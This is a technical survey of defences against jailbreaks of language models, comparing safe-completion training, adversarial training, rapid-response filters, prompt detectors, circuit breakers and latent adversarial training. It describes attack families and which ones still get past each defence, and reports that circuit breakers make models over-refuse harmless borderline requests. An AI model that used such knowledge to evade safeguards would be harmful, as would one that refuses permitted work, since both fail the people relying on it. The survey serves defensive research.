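Yuan and colleagues compared a refusal-trained model with a safe-completion version that differed only in its safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on openly malicious requests for illicit help. In a separate comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained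 answer more helpful 30% of the time.

GPT-5 was also safer than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, though the two models differ in many other ways. On 620 requests related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These experiments used ordinary traffic, so they do not measure resistance to held-out attacks. An experiment by Kim and colleagues gives reason for caution. They trained models to avoid the word "purple", also favouring one answer over another solely for its content, and optimised strings still defeated the training. A reward for safe answers brings the training signal closer to the harm, but the developer computes it only during training. In use, the model has to rely on what it learned from earlier requests to answer each new one safely.

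Other researchers' results suggest that wording still matters. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks, with four paraphrases of each ambiguous version. Responses to ambiguous requests often changed when the requests were paraphrased. GPT-5.4 scored highest on helpfulness, with unsafe answers counted as zero, but reached only 0.56 out of 1.

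Keeping an answer general did not reliably make it safe either, because a general answer can still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. Models were much safer when they turned the request into a different, harmless task and helped with that. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the judgments and GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts. Both were also tested, so small differences in the rankings may not mean much.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines reasoning about safety with rewards for the content of the answer. It gives separate rewards for assessing the request's safety, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two consistent, and offering useful advice. For each training request, a language model first lists harmful content that a response might contain, so the judge has something specific to look for. The researchers report better safety and less over-refusal than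 earlier methods on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. If other groups confirm this, the trade-off that Ri and colleagues observed may come from the methods they tested rather than from reasoning itself.

### What refusal adds to other safeguards

Refusal training still stops most people who ask for forbidden help directly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested eight models without o1's extended reasoning, and seven complied with at most 6% of plainly worded harmful requests, according to their main judge. A filter behind such a model has fewer harmful answers to catch. Anyone who wants more help than that has to disguise their requests, and some disguises make the model less accurate, as Cunningham and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.

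Safe-completion training can also limit the damage when another safeguard fails. If GPT-5's unsafe answers are usually milder than o3's, an answer that gets past a filter is less likely to contain the details most useful for causing harm.

These benefits depend on attackers not having access to the model's weights. Qi and colleagues found that a few steps of further training on harmful examples raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%. Recovery examples reduced this weakness in several cases but did not remove it. Refusal training is therefore most useful when a company runs the model on its own servers, where the company can also check the model's output before anyone reads it.

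## Defences built from examples of known attacks

When developers learn of a new jailbreak, they can collect examples of it and train against them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fixed one weakness this way with a few hundred refusals. Attackers may find other weaknesses, so developers can also generate attacks before outsiders do and respond quickly to the ones they miss. There may also be fewer weaknesses than there seem to be, if new jailbreaks mostly reuse parts of old ones.

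### Training against an attack that keeps changing

Adversarial training is a loop. A program attacks the current model, the developer trains the model to refuse those attacks, and the program then attacks the updated model. If θ stands for the model's weights, x for a harmful request and A₀ for the attacks that the program can produce, the aim is to find

min_θ Σₓ max_{a ∈ A₀} L(θ, a(x))

where the loss L is high when the model complies. The inner maximum is the worst attack on each request, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to withstand it. The formula promises nothing about attacks outside A₀.

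The search for attacks is slow. Mazeika and colleagues built a version of the loop called R2D2, short for Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, around an attack named GCG, which optimises a string of tokens for each harmful request. Producing one such string for a 7-billion-parameter model took 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. They therefore kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved them a little at a time. Each of the 500 training steps had two parts:

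1. The program drew eight attacks from the pool and ran five more rounds of optimisation on them against the current model.
2. It then updated the model to make compliance with those attacks less likely and a fixed refusal more likely, while also training on ordinary conversations to keep the model useful.

For an attack x that aims at a target text t, the two safety losses are

L_away = − log(1 − P(t | x))
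L_toward = − log P(refusal | x)

The program reset a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep the attacks varied. The run took 128 processor-hours (16 hours on eight processors), whereas generating eight new attacks from scratch at every step would have taken more than 1,300.

R2D2, an adversarially trained Mistral model, worked very well against GCG. Even when GCG optimised its strings against the finished model, it succeeded only 5.9% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Zou and colleagues compared R2D2 with a refusal-trained Mistral model and also measured how well it resisted other attacks.

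| Attack | Refusal training | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 57.8% | 16.5% |
| GCG, the attack used in training | 88.7% | 7.8% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% | 14.2% |
| Other languages | 34.1% | 4.7% |
| First words of the answer supplied | 95.0% | 46.9% |
| PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request | 69.5% | 59.9% |
| TAP-Transfer, which reuses rewrites made for another model | 85.8% | 68.7% |

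Training against one attack also helped against others. Success rates for human-written jailbreaks fell by about four fifths, although R2D2 used none of them in training. But PAIR's success rate fell by only 14% and TAP-Transfer's by 20%, plausibly because GCG adds a string to a plainly worded request, whereas PAIR and TAP rewrite the request. Mazeika and colleagues noticed the same weakness and suggested training against several dissimilar attacks at once.

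The loss in the model's usefulness is less certain. In Zou and colleagues' comparison, R2D2 scored 6.00 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversational ability, and the refusal-trained model scored 7.60. Mazeika and colleagues reported 6.0 and 6.5 for the same two models. R2D2 also started from Mistral's base model and had only supervised fine-tuning, so some of the difference may not come from adversarial training.

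### Letting a second model invent the attacks

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, widened A₀ by replacing the fixed attack with a language model that learns new attacks. They had GPT-4o extract attack strategies from ten research papers. The attacking model used these to disguise requests from a pool of 4,000, and generated new strategies from its failed attempts. The researchers fine-tuned it on its successful attacks, trained the defending model to refuse them, and then began a second round.

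The defender started with Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers, so it was already hard to attack. Given eight attempts at each of 100 new requests, the trained attacker still succeeded at least once on 73%. The defender's first round of training cut this success rate to 4%. Further training of the attacker raised it to 9%, and the defender's second round lowered it to 7%.

Fictional scenarios and role-play fell from about a quarter of the successful strategies in the first round to less than 5% in the second, when neutral technical language and indirect questions were the most common. The attacker also came up with strategies that were in none of the ten papers, including one that resembled a known type of multi-turn attack.

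Wang and colleagues kept five other attacks out of the training loop. Four rarely worked even on the original defender. The fifth succeeded 100% of the time at the start, 96% after one round and 38% after two. The true rates may be much lower, because these come from a rule-based judge, and a language-model judge classified most of the original defender's answers as safe. This attack never succeeded against a model hardened by latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's representations instead of the prompt. But the trained attacker succeeded against that model on 60% of requests.

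The defender's average score on general tests hardly changed, from 56.2 to 56.3, but some individual scores fell. Accuracy on school mathematics problems dropped from 75.4% to 68.5%, while one of the two programming scores rose sharply.

A defence can also get more from the same examples by changing what the model learns from them. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs each plain harmful request with a jailbroken version and trains the model to respond to both in the same way. This teaches the model that the disguise should make no difference, which is closer to targeting the harm than teaching it a list of disguises. However, the 100 training pairs and the 100 test requests all used jailbreaks from the PAIR family, so the experiment does not show whether the training also works against other kinds of jailbreak.

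### Patching a filter after the first sighting

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume in *Rapid Response* that some attacks will get through. They point out that attackers have publicly broken many defences within hours of release, and propose that developers watch for new jailbreaks and use a few examples of each to block its whole class.

The main difficulty is having too few examples to train on. Peng and colleagues solve this with "jailbreak proliferation". A language model receives one observed jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes new prompts in the same style for other harmful requests. The researchers generated 1,000 of these prompts for each strategy, mixed them with harmless prompts, and fine-tuned a filter that checks each prompt before the main model answers.

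They tested the method on six strategies and three models, including GPT-4o. For each strategy, they also prepared a variant that the filter had not seen, such as a different code for an attack that encodes its requests. After one example of each strategy, the retrained filter cut the average attack success rate by 99.6% on the original strategies and by 93.6% on the variants. Most of the benefit came from proliferation. The average success rate across both sets was 12% without it and about 1.3% with all the generated prompts.

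The filter refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before, but the test may understate how often it would refuse harmless prompts in general, because those used in training and testing came from the same collection of conversations. Peng and colleagues also tried having a language model write search patterns for the attacks. These patterns worked well on the strategies they were written for and noticeably worse on the variants.

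These are very good results for so little data. But the variants were modifications of strategies that the filter had already seen, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would block a new one. To block a new strategy, the developer has to notice the first successful attacks and patch the filter again. If attackers obtain r harmful answers a day and the developer takes T days to find and block the attack, the attackers obtain about r · T answers in total. A developer might accept the release of a hundred insults, but not of one usable protocol for a biological weapon. Peng and colleagues make the same point, and add that rapid response suits threats in which an attacker needs many exchanges with the model or tries a jailbreak on something minor first.

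To notice an attack, a developer must also recognise the harmful answers it produced. The experiments assume that developers can identify jailbroken answers after the model has sent them, perhaps with a check too slow or expensive to run on every answer in real time. Rapid response therefore needs a reliable test for harmful outputs, which it uses to build a better filter for inputs. Developers can get some of the examples by paying people to report jailbreaks, provided that well-meaning testers find the same attacks as malicious users and find them first.

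### Do new jailbreaks reuse old parts?

Defending against new attacks would be much easier if attackers drew on a limited set of tricks. In *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2025), Dabas, Huynh and colleagues propose that new jailbreaks mostly recombine skills found in earlier ones. If so, a developer could extract those skills and train a model on many combinations of them, which might cover attacks that nobody has written yet.

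*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) had already tried a similar method on a large scale. The researchers collected 16,854 harmful prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. They identified 35 tactics by reading about 200 of the prompts, then had GPT-4 find those tactics and new ones in the full collection. GPT-4 found 105,438 uses of tactics, about six per prompt, which the researchers grouped by meaning into 5,688 clusters. To create training data, they had language models rewrite plain harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics.

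The researchers trained a small Llama 2 model on 200,000 safety examples together with general data. New attacks made by the same method succeeded against it 1.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for a model that had learned to refuse only from the examples in a standard training set. Jailbreaks that another group had collected succeeded 14.0% of the time, compared with 49.7%. The training carried over well to new combinations but less well to attacks from other sources.

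Half of the safety examples were harmless, and many of those imitated the style of a jailbreak. A model trained only on the harmful half refused 54.4% of harmless prompts written in that style, compared with 1.6% for the model trained on both halves. Without the harmless examples, the model had apparently learned to refuse prompts because of their style.

The counts in *WildTeaming at Scale* give some idea of how incomplete a collection of known tactics can be. Prompts from two public collections of conversations yielded 2,526 and 3,903 clusters of tactics separately and 5,688 together, so only about 740 clusters must have appeared in both. If either collection had contained nearly every tactic, the overlap would have been far larger. The counts depend on how similar two tactics must be to count as one. Coarser grouping would give a shorter list with more overlap, but a coarse category such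 as "role-play" is also less useful for teaching a model what to refuse.

*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (Kang, Dabas and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of grouping descriptions by comparing attacks inside the model. The researchers recorded how the middle layers of a Mistral model represented 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers published over two years. When they reduced these representations to two dimensions, prompts from different families overlapped substantially, which suggests that many attacks with different wording have similar effects on the model. The overlap is weak evidence for a short list of skills, because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can make distinct things overlap. Even 25 dimensions kept only 73% of the variation.

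They also tested whether the overlap is useful. Given a set S of prompts already chosen for training, their method adds the prompt i whose reduced representation z is farthest from all of them:

i = argmaxᵢ min_{j ∈ S} ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖

This avoids filling a small training set with near-duplicates. With 100 training prompts chosen this way, the model refused 940 of 2,000 test attacks that Dabas and colleagues had composed from their skills, and 498 of 2,000 from the WildTeaming data. With prompts chosen at random, it refused 905 and 461. The advantage is consistent but small, and more than half of the attacks in each set still did not get an outright refusal. Refusals were also still rising quickly with the number of examples. They should have levelled off if a few dozen prompts had covered all the skills that matter.

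Even with a complete list of tactics, a developer could not enumerate every attack. There are about 4 × 10²² ways to choose seven tactics from 5,688, without counting the different ways to word them. The hypothesis offers a better way to sample attacks, because a model that learns each skill separately may refuse combinations it has never seen, as the WildTeaming model largely did.

The list is unlikely to stay complete. Wang and colleagues' attacking model went beyond its source papers after two rounds of training, and Wei and colleagues warned that models keep gaining abilities their safety training does not cover. Because attacks recombine existing parts, defenders could at best finish the list for one model at one time. That would still be valuable, since attackers would have to invent something new instead of rearranging what exists.

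### Detectors that learn the wrong cue

Many developers leave the main model unchanged and train a separate detector to screen prompts. Published detectors often score almost perfectly. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that much of this success can come from how researchers test the detectors.

Fomin combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The malicious ones included jailbreaks, plainly harmful requests, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model has been asked to process, such as an email. The detector was a linear probe on a Llama model's representation at the end of the user's message, so it used only the prompt. In the usual test, which holds back some prompts from every dataset, the probe had an AUC of 0.996, meaning it scored a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. The AUC fell to 0.912 when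 Fomin held back a whole dataset at a time.

The drop was severe on some datasets. A probe trained without HarmBench caught 42.8% of HarmBench's harmful requests, and one trained without a collection of ordinary office emails flagged 17.4% of those emails as malicious. The three other models Fomin tested had overall gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The likely explanation is that the datasets are easy to tell apart. Eleven of them contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a detector can get the right answer by recognising the source. A second classifier using the same representations identified a prompt's dataset 89.1% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none came close to eliminating the gap. One removed the directions in the representation that best identified the dataset, but this made the probe worse, apparently because some of those directions also helped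 separate malicious from harmless prompts. Fomin does not claim that these shortcuts cause the whole gap, because deleting 14 suspicious features from a related detector barely changed its score.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) describes a similar problem in models trained to resist attacks while using tools. If a word appears mostly in the malicious training examples, training rewards the model for reacting to that word. Attacks that avoid it then get through, and harmless text that contains it triggers a refusal. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested jailbreak detectors on datasets they had not been trained on. Its new method lowered the average false alarm rate from 47.3% to 32.6%, but raised the share of missed attacks from 16.7% to 26.1%. Neither detector would be usable on ordinary traffic at those rates.

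Such detectors are weak on new data, but they can still supplement existing filters. In Fomin's comparison, Llama Guard, a widely used open filter, caught 97.4% of plainly harmful requests but only 28.9% of jailbreaks. The probe caught 71.2% of jailbreaks from datasets it had not been trained on, but it also wrongly flagged 6.8% of harmless prompts, compared with Llama Guard's 3.0%.

*DoubtProbe* tries to avoid misleading cues by not training on attacks. A language model converts the prompt into a structured outline, then rebuilds the prompt from the outline alone. A comparison step checks for important content that is missing or changed. A request scattered through code or split into fragments should often lose or change content in this process, while an honest request should usually come through intact. A harmful request disguised in fluent prose may also come through intact, so a second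 step checks the original prompt for harmful intent.

With a 72-billion-parameter model running the checks, DoubtProbe cut the attack success rate from 15.2% to 0.1% on requests disguised as code, and from 29.3% to 10.0% on a broader benchmark. Its false alarm rates on two sets of harmless prompts were 2.2% and 1.6%. It worked better on the attacks that depend most on structure, as its design would suggest. On the others, it relies more on inferring what the user really wants from the prompt alone. The main model writes its answer while the checks run, and the system holds the answer back until they finish, but neither check examines the answer itself.

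## Circuit breakers: interrupting the internal states behind harmful answers

Circuit breakers interrupt a model when its representations match those of harmful output. They act later than a detector that checks only the prompt, which has to predict how the model will respond.

Zou and colleagues call their main version representation rerouting. It is a short extra round of training, after which the internal states that used to produce a harmful answer instead produce nonsense or a refusal.

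### How rerouting changes the model

The training uses two collections of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers from many categories, written by a language model without safety training. The retain set contains text that the model should keep handling as before, including ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Zou and colleagues removed harmful examples that closely resembled the HarmBench requests because they used those requests for testing.

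Llama-3-8B-Instruct already refuses most harmful requests, which makes it hard to produce the internal states behind harmful answers. If a training example begins with the request, the model may be in the state that precedes a refusal, and training would disrupt the refusal instead of the harm. The researchers therefore removed the requests and kept the harmful answers, which puts the model in the state it would reach after an attack had bypassed its refusal. In a comparison over six attacks, adding text that bypasses refusal in this way to the training data lowered the average attack success rate from 5.8% to 2.5%.

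They also put refusals into the Llama model's retain set. Without these refusals, attack success fell to 0.6%, but the model's score on the MT-Bench conversation test dropped from 8.0 to 7.7.

During training, a program compares the changing model with a frozen copy of the original. Let r_old(x) and r_new(x) be their representations of the same text x. For a harmful text x_s and a retained text x_r, the two losses are

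L_s = ReLU( cos( r_old(x_s), r_new(x_s) ) )
L_r = ‖ r_old(x_r) − r_new(x_r) ‖₂

The cosine similarity cos(u, v) is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rerouting loss L_s is therefore high when the new model represents harmful text as the old one did. The retain loss L_r is how far training has moved the representation of harmless text.

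The program minimises a weighted sum whose weights change from step to step:

L = c_s · L_s + c_r · L_r, with c_s = α · (1 − t/2T) and c_r = α · t/2T

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, and α is a constant, which Zou and colleagues set to 10 for Llama and 5 for Mistral. Suppose that representations had two numbers instead of 4,096, and that the original model represented a harmful text as (3, 4). With α = 10, training might go like this:

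| | Start | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| New representation of the harmful text | (3, 4) | (5, 0) | (4, −3) |
| Rerouting loss L_s | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Retain loss L_r | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Weights c_s and c_r | 10 and 0 | 7.5 and 2.5 | 5 and 5 |
| Total loss L | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |

At the start the two models are identical, so the whole loss comes from the harmful text. Moving the representations of harmless text adds nothing to the loss at first, but the penalty rises as training goes on, and most of that movement has to be undone. Because of the ReLU, turning the harmful representation all the way round to (−3, −4) would reduce the loss no further than turning it to a right angle.

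A right angle is also easy to reach, because almost any two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The developer therefore does not have to choose where the harmful representations should go. Zou and colleagues also tried random destinations, including a loss from RMU, an unlearning method, but these made training less stable or gave a worse balance between safety and ability.

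Training applied the losses at layers 10 and 20 and changed only small add-on matrices in the layers up to the 20th. The 150 steps took 20 minutes on one data-centre processor, a small fraction of what R2D2 needed. The layers above the 20th keep their old weights but receive vectors unlike those they were trained on, which probably explains why the output becomes incoherent.

When the researchers supplied the first words of a harmful answer to the Llama model, its representations diverged from the original ones before it wrote anything, but in a Mistral example with a disguised keyword, they diverged only once the model was writing. Zou and colleagues describe the later divergence as a common pattern under attack, in which the model starts a harmful answer, then lapses into meaningless text before it reveals anything dangerous.

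### Results against attacks the training did not include

Zou and colleagues tested both models in ten settings, one of them a plain request with no attack. These are the attack success rates before and after rerouting:

| Setting | Mistral-7B before | After | Llama-3-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
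| AutoDAN, an automated attack | 93.4% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| TAP-Transfer | 85.8% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Other languages | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| First words of the answer supplied | 95.0% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised input embeddings | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Altered representations | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
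| Average | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

The last two attacks need access to the model's internals. One optimises the input embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens), and the other changes the representations directly.

The training data contained no examples of any of these attacks, yet their success rates fell in every setting. Attacks on R2D2 succeeded 31.7% of the time on average in the same tests, and it did better than rerouting only against GCG, which it had been trained on, and against attacks in other languages. Not all of the attacks were strictly held out, because the researchers chose their training settings using fixed attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. Rerouting barely affected general ability. MT-Bench scores fell from 7.60 to 7.53 for Mistral and from 8.05 to 8.00 for Llama.

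The method also worked on a model that accepts images. An attacker can alter an image's pixels until the model complies with a harmful request, and defending image classifiers against this kind of manipulation has been an open problem for years. On 133 harmful pairs of images and text, the attack succeeded 91.0% of the time on the original model and 14.3% after rerouting. An instruction to refuse unsafe questions helped when there was no attack, but with altered images the attack still succeeded 96.2% of the time. Rerouting barely changed the model's scores on two tests of image understanding.

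The results were similar for agents, which act by calling software functions. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful actions, such as sending a fraudulent email. The Llama model carried out 58% of them before rerouting and 8% after. When the researchers forced it to begin its response with a function call, the figures were 82% and 14%. The model's score on a standard function-calling test rose slightly after rerouting, from 74.8 to 76.0.

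In both experiments, the circuit breaker set included harmful examples of the relevant kind. The results therefore show that rerouting can work with images and actions, but they don't show that training on text alone would protect a model in those settings.

### Reading the representations without changing them

A developer could also leave the model as it is and watch for harmful representations. Zou and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on the same harmful and harmless text, one linear and one a small neural network. A probe checked every token of the answer, and if it flagged any of them, the system stopped and sent a refusal instead. The researchers set the probes' thresholds so that they blocked about as many ordinary requests as the rerouted models refused. The following averages cover five of the ten settings:

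| Defence | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| With a linear probe | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| With a neural-network probe | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| With rerouting | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Much of the benefit of circuit breakers evidently comes from checking internal states throughout the answer, which even a weighted sum of those states can do fairly well. On Mistral, the neural-network probe beat rerouting against human-written jailbreaks and optimised embeddings. But the comparison favours the probes, because none of the attacks was designed to evade them. An attacker who knew about a probe could search for prompts that get a harmful answer from the model without triggering the probe. Zou and colleagues suggest combining probes with rerouting.

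### Coverage moves from attacks to harms

To test protection against kinds of harm left out of the training, Zou and colleagues divided the harmful examples into six categories and trained a separate Llama model on each. They then attacked every model with requests from all six. Each model was well protected in its own category, and its protection in the others depended largely on how similar the harm was to its training examples. Training on a broad category, harmful and illegal activities, generalized better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

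The protection worked better on unfamiliar categories in Mistral models, where the researchers call it "relatively robust" to the change. Two small models are too few to show which result is typical. A developer who has not tested a particular model should probably plan for the worse result.

This experiment qualifies the claim that circuit breakers work regardless of the attack. Rerouting greatly reduced the need to anticipate attacks, but the developer still has to anticipate harms. Someone who trains a model on examples of fraud and violence can expect some protection against new ways of disguising requests for those harms. The same training may do little against requests for help sabotaging a water supply, even plainly worded ones, leaving refusal training to stop them.

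That is still better, because rewording a request does not add to the list of harms. However, each harm needs example answers realistic enough to evoke the right internal state. For weapons, this means producing some of the material the defence is supposed to suppress.

### What later tests found

Other researchers have confirmed that the released models resist many attacks. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, ran eight sets of tests, which partly overlapped with the original ten. The average attack success rate was 8.0% on the rerouted Llama model and 11.7% on the rerouted Mistral model, compared with 34.0% and 60.6% without circuit breakers.

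The protection is weaker against attackers with full access to the model. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) reports that stronger optimisation of the input embeddings succeeded every time against both released models. This threat mainly concerns models whose weights are public.

Multi-turn conversations are a more practical concern for a company that keeps its weights private, but Zou and colleagues studied only single-turn ones. In *D-Judge* (2026), circuit breakers cut the average success rate of five multi-turn attacks on Llama-3-8B from 45.6% to 17.0%. This is a substantial improvement, but 17.0% is more than four times the average in the original tests. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) found that one multi-turn attack still succeeded in 54.2% of attempts, according to an automated scorer.

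*D-Judge* also describes a defence that makes up some of the difference. Many automated attacks use a judge model to score each answer and decide what to try next. The defence rewrites the answers without changing their meaning so that the scores mislead the attacker. Together with circuit breakers, it reduced the average attack success rate to 3.0%. An attacker who reads the answers personally would not depend on those scores.

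Better training data also helps. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, added requests from multi-turn attacks, paired with harmful answers, to the circuit breaker set. On Llama-3-8B, the success rates of three multi-turn attacks fell from 58.5% to 16.5%, from 25.0% to 0.5%, and from 34.0% to 10.0%. The first attack comes from the same work as the added requests, so it was not held out.

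The biggest drawback of circuit breakers is over-refusal, which the original tests understated. Zou and colleagues measured it on 500 everyday requests, where the Llama model's refusals rose by four percentage points. OR-Bench is a harder test, made up of harmless requests that sound harmful. When outside researchers ran the released Llama model on a sample of it, refusals rose from 4% to 38.5%. Both measurements can be right, since few everyday requests come near a forbidden subject, but a nurse asking about overdoses or a novelist asking about poisons would be refused more often.

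One reason, suggested by Yousefpour and colleagues' results, may be that the training preserves helpfulness best on the kinds of harmless request it includes. On XSTest, another set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the released Llama model answered 85.8%, about the same as the original model. On harmless prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, it answered only 52.4%, down from 92.0%. The retain set included XSTest but not WildJailbreak. If this explanation is right, the developer has to cover borderline harmless requests in training as well as harms.

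When Yousefpour and colleagues trained circuit breakers on their own data, which included WildJailbreak prompts, the Llama model answered 89.2% of the harmless ones and was almost as resistant to attack as the released version. On Mistral, the same change raised the share of harmless prompts answered from 82.0% to 97.6%, but it also raised average attack success from 11.7% to 19.2%.

Lu and colleagues traced the problem to the representations. After rerouting, the model's representations of borderline harmless requests, such as a question about how methamphetamine damages the body, were mixed in with those of harmful ones. Their method, X-Boundary, adds a loss that pushes the two groups apart:

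L_sep = ReLU( cos( r_new(refusal), r_old(borderline harmless text) ) )

X-Boundary uses refusals because rerouting, combined with refusals in the retain set, turns most harmful representations into refusal-like ones. Circuit breakers trained on multi-turn attacks had raised the Llama model's refusal rate on OR-Bench from 8% to 36%. X-Boundary brought the rate back to 8% with almost no change in attack success. On another test of harmless requests, it reduced refusals from 52.0% to 28.7%, still about twice the original model's 13.7%. The separation slightly weakened the defense on Mistral and Qwen models, where attack success was one to four percentage points higher than with ordinary circuit breakers.

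Lu and colleagues also warn that a low attack success rate means little if the model refuses many harmless requests. Some of the protection in the original results may have come from the model being quicker to refuse anything that sounded suspicious, which a developer can achieve without circuit breakers.

### Training a model with its representations disturbed

Latent adversarial training also works on representations, but keeps the usual aim of teaching the model to behave well. Ordinary adversarial training searches for harmful prompts, of which there are far too many to cover. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, search instead for disturbances to the model's internal state. Let f be the layers up to some point in the model and g the layers after it. For an input x with the desired output y, they look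 for

min_θ Σₓ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L( g( f(x) + δ ), y )

The inner step finds the vector δ, of length at most ε, that most disrupts the model's output when added to the representation f(x). The outer step adjusts the weights θ so that the model gives the right output despite δ. This doesn't require knowing which prompt would produce δ, and many such vectors correspond to no possible prompt. Casper and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the extra coverage may include failures that a search through prompts would miss.

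The clearest result for latent training came from an image classifier tested against 18 kinds of attack kept out of training. Latent training improved the trade-off between accuracy on normal images and accuracy under attack by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. On a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries in text, its advantage over disturbing the embeddings was only about 1%.

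The same experiments show that training against one kind of failure can make another worse. Most versions of the image classifier given ordinary adversarial training became more vulnerable to the new attacks. In some configurations, both kinds of training also strengthened a trojan, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that the researchers had planted in a language model.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) aims the disturbances at particular harms. Each training example has a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. The inner step searches for the disturbance that makes the harmful answer most likely, and the outer step trains the model to refuse despite it. The method disturbs only the representations of the request, at four layers spread through the model.

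They combined this with refusal training and with disturbances to the input embeddings. On Llama-3-8B, supplying the first words of an answer succeeded 48.8% of the time against the original model, 13.5% after refusal training alone and 6.8% after the combined training. PAIR succeeded 8.9%, 14.3% and 3.3% of the time, respectively. The model answered almost as many harmless requests as before, but its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. In a separate comparison on Llama 2, the method resisted attacks better on average than R2D2 and used about 1/36 of the processor time.

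The researchers still found jailbreaks by hand, and Wang and colleagues' trained attacker later defeated a model hardened this way on most requests. Like circuit breakers, targeted latent training depends on its examples of harm, because the program searches only for disturbances that lead to the harmful answers in the data.

### Giving harmful representations somewhere to go

The rerouting loss rewards the model for moving a harmful representation away from its old direction, but it does not directly measure whether the harmful answer has become less likely. *Training with Honeypots* (2026) builds on circuit breakers to make a model's failures less useful to attackers. It points out that a model could learn to disguise the representation and still be able to write the answer, so it adds a limit on the probability of the harmful tokens.

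Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, address a related weakness. They show mathematically that the circuit breaker loss is a special case of a more general one, with two useful parts missing. It does not push harmful and harmless representations apart, and it does not draw the harmful ones together, which would favour a uniform response such as a refusal. Their version for a harmful text x is

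L_harm = ReLU( d( r_new(x), c ) − d( r_new(x), r_old(x) ) + m )

where d is a distance, c is the average of the new harmful representations in the current batch, and m is a margin. If x lies 0.6 from the average and 0.8 from its old position, and m is 0.5, the loss is 0.3. It reaches zero once the old position is farther away than the average by at least the margin. A matching loss keeps harmless text near its old position and away from c.

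The researchers also borrowed from latent adversarial training. They put a small attack module inside the model to disturb its representations and draw out harmful answers, then trained the defence on the resulting states. These states are harder examples than plain requests, which the model usually refuses.

They attacked Llama-3-8B with optimised embeddings, made six attempts at each request and used a judge that scores how useful an answer is. The attack succeeded on 90.2% of requests with the original model, 29.3% with circuit breakers and 4.9% with the new method. The new method hardly changed general ability. Accuracy on school mathematics went from 75.4% to 74.9%, whereas Yousefpour and colleagues' defence, which also builds on circuit breakers, lowered it to 49.1%. Mistral remained more vulnerable. Training the Llama model took up to 12 hours on one processor instead of 20 minutes.

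The measured attack success rate depended heavily on the judge. With the HarmBench judge, it was 90.2% instead of 29.3% against circuit breakers, and 75.6% instead of 4.9% against the new method. Simko and colleagues think this judge's verdicts tend to be based on the first few words of an answer, even when the rest is nonsense. Circuit breakers often produce such answers, so tests that use the HarmBench judge can make them look worse than they are.

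Simko and colleagues made a measurement that bears on Zou and colleagues' premise that the representation behind a harmful answer does not depend on the attack. They took 159 harmful requests with their answers, translated them into five languages and randomly changed their capitalization. For each altered text, they divided the distance that training had moved its representation by the distance it had moved the original's, and kept the lowest ratio for each request. A ratio of 1 would mean that the defence affected the altered text as strongly as the original. These lowest ratios averaged 0.63 for circuit breakers and 0.80 for the new method. Most of the effect carried over to the altered texts, but some was lost even when only the language or capitalization had changed.

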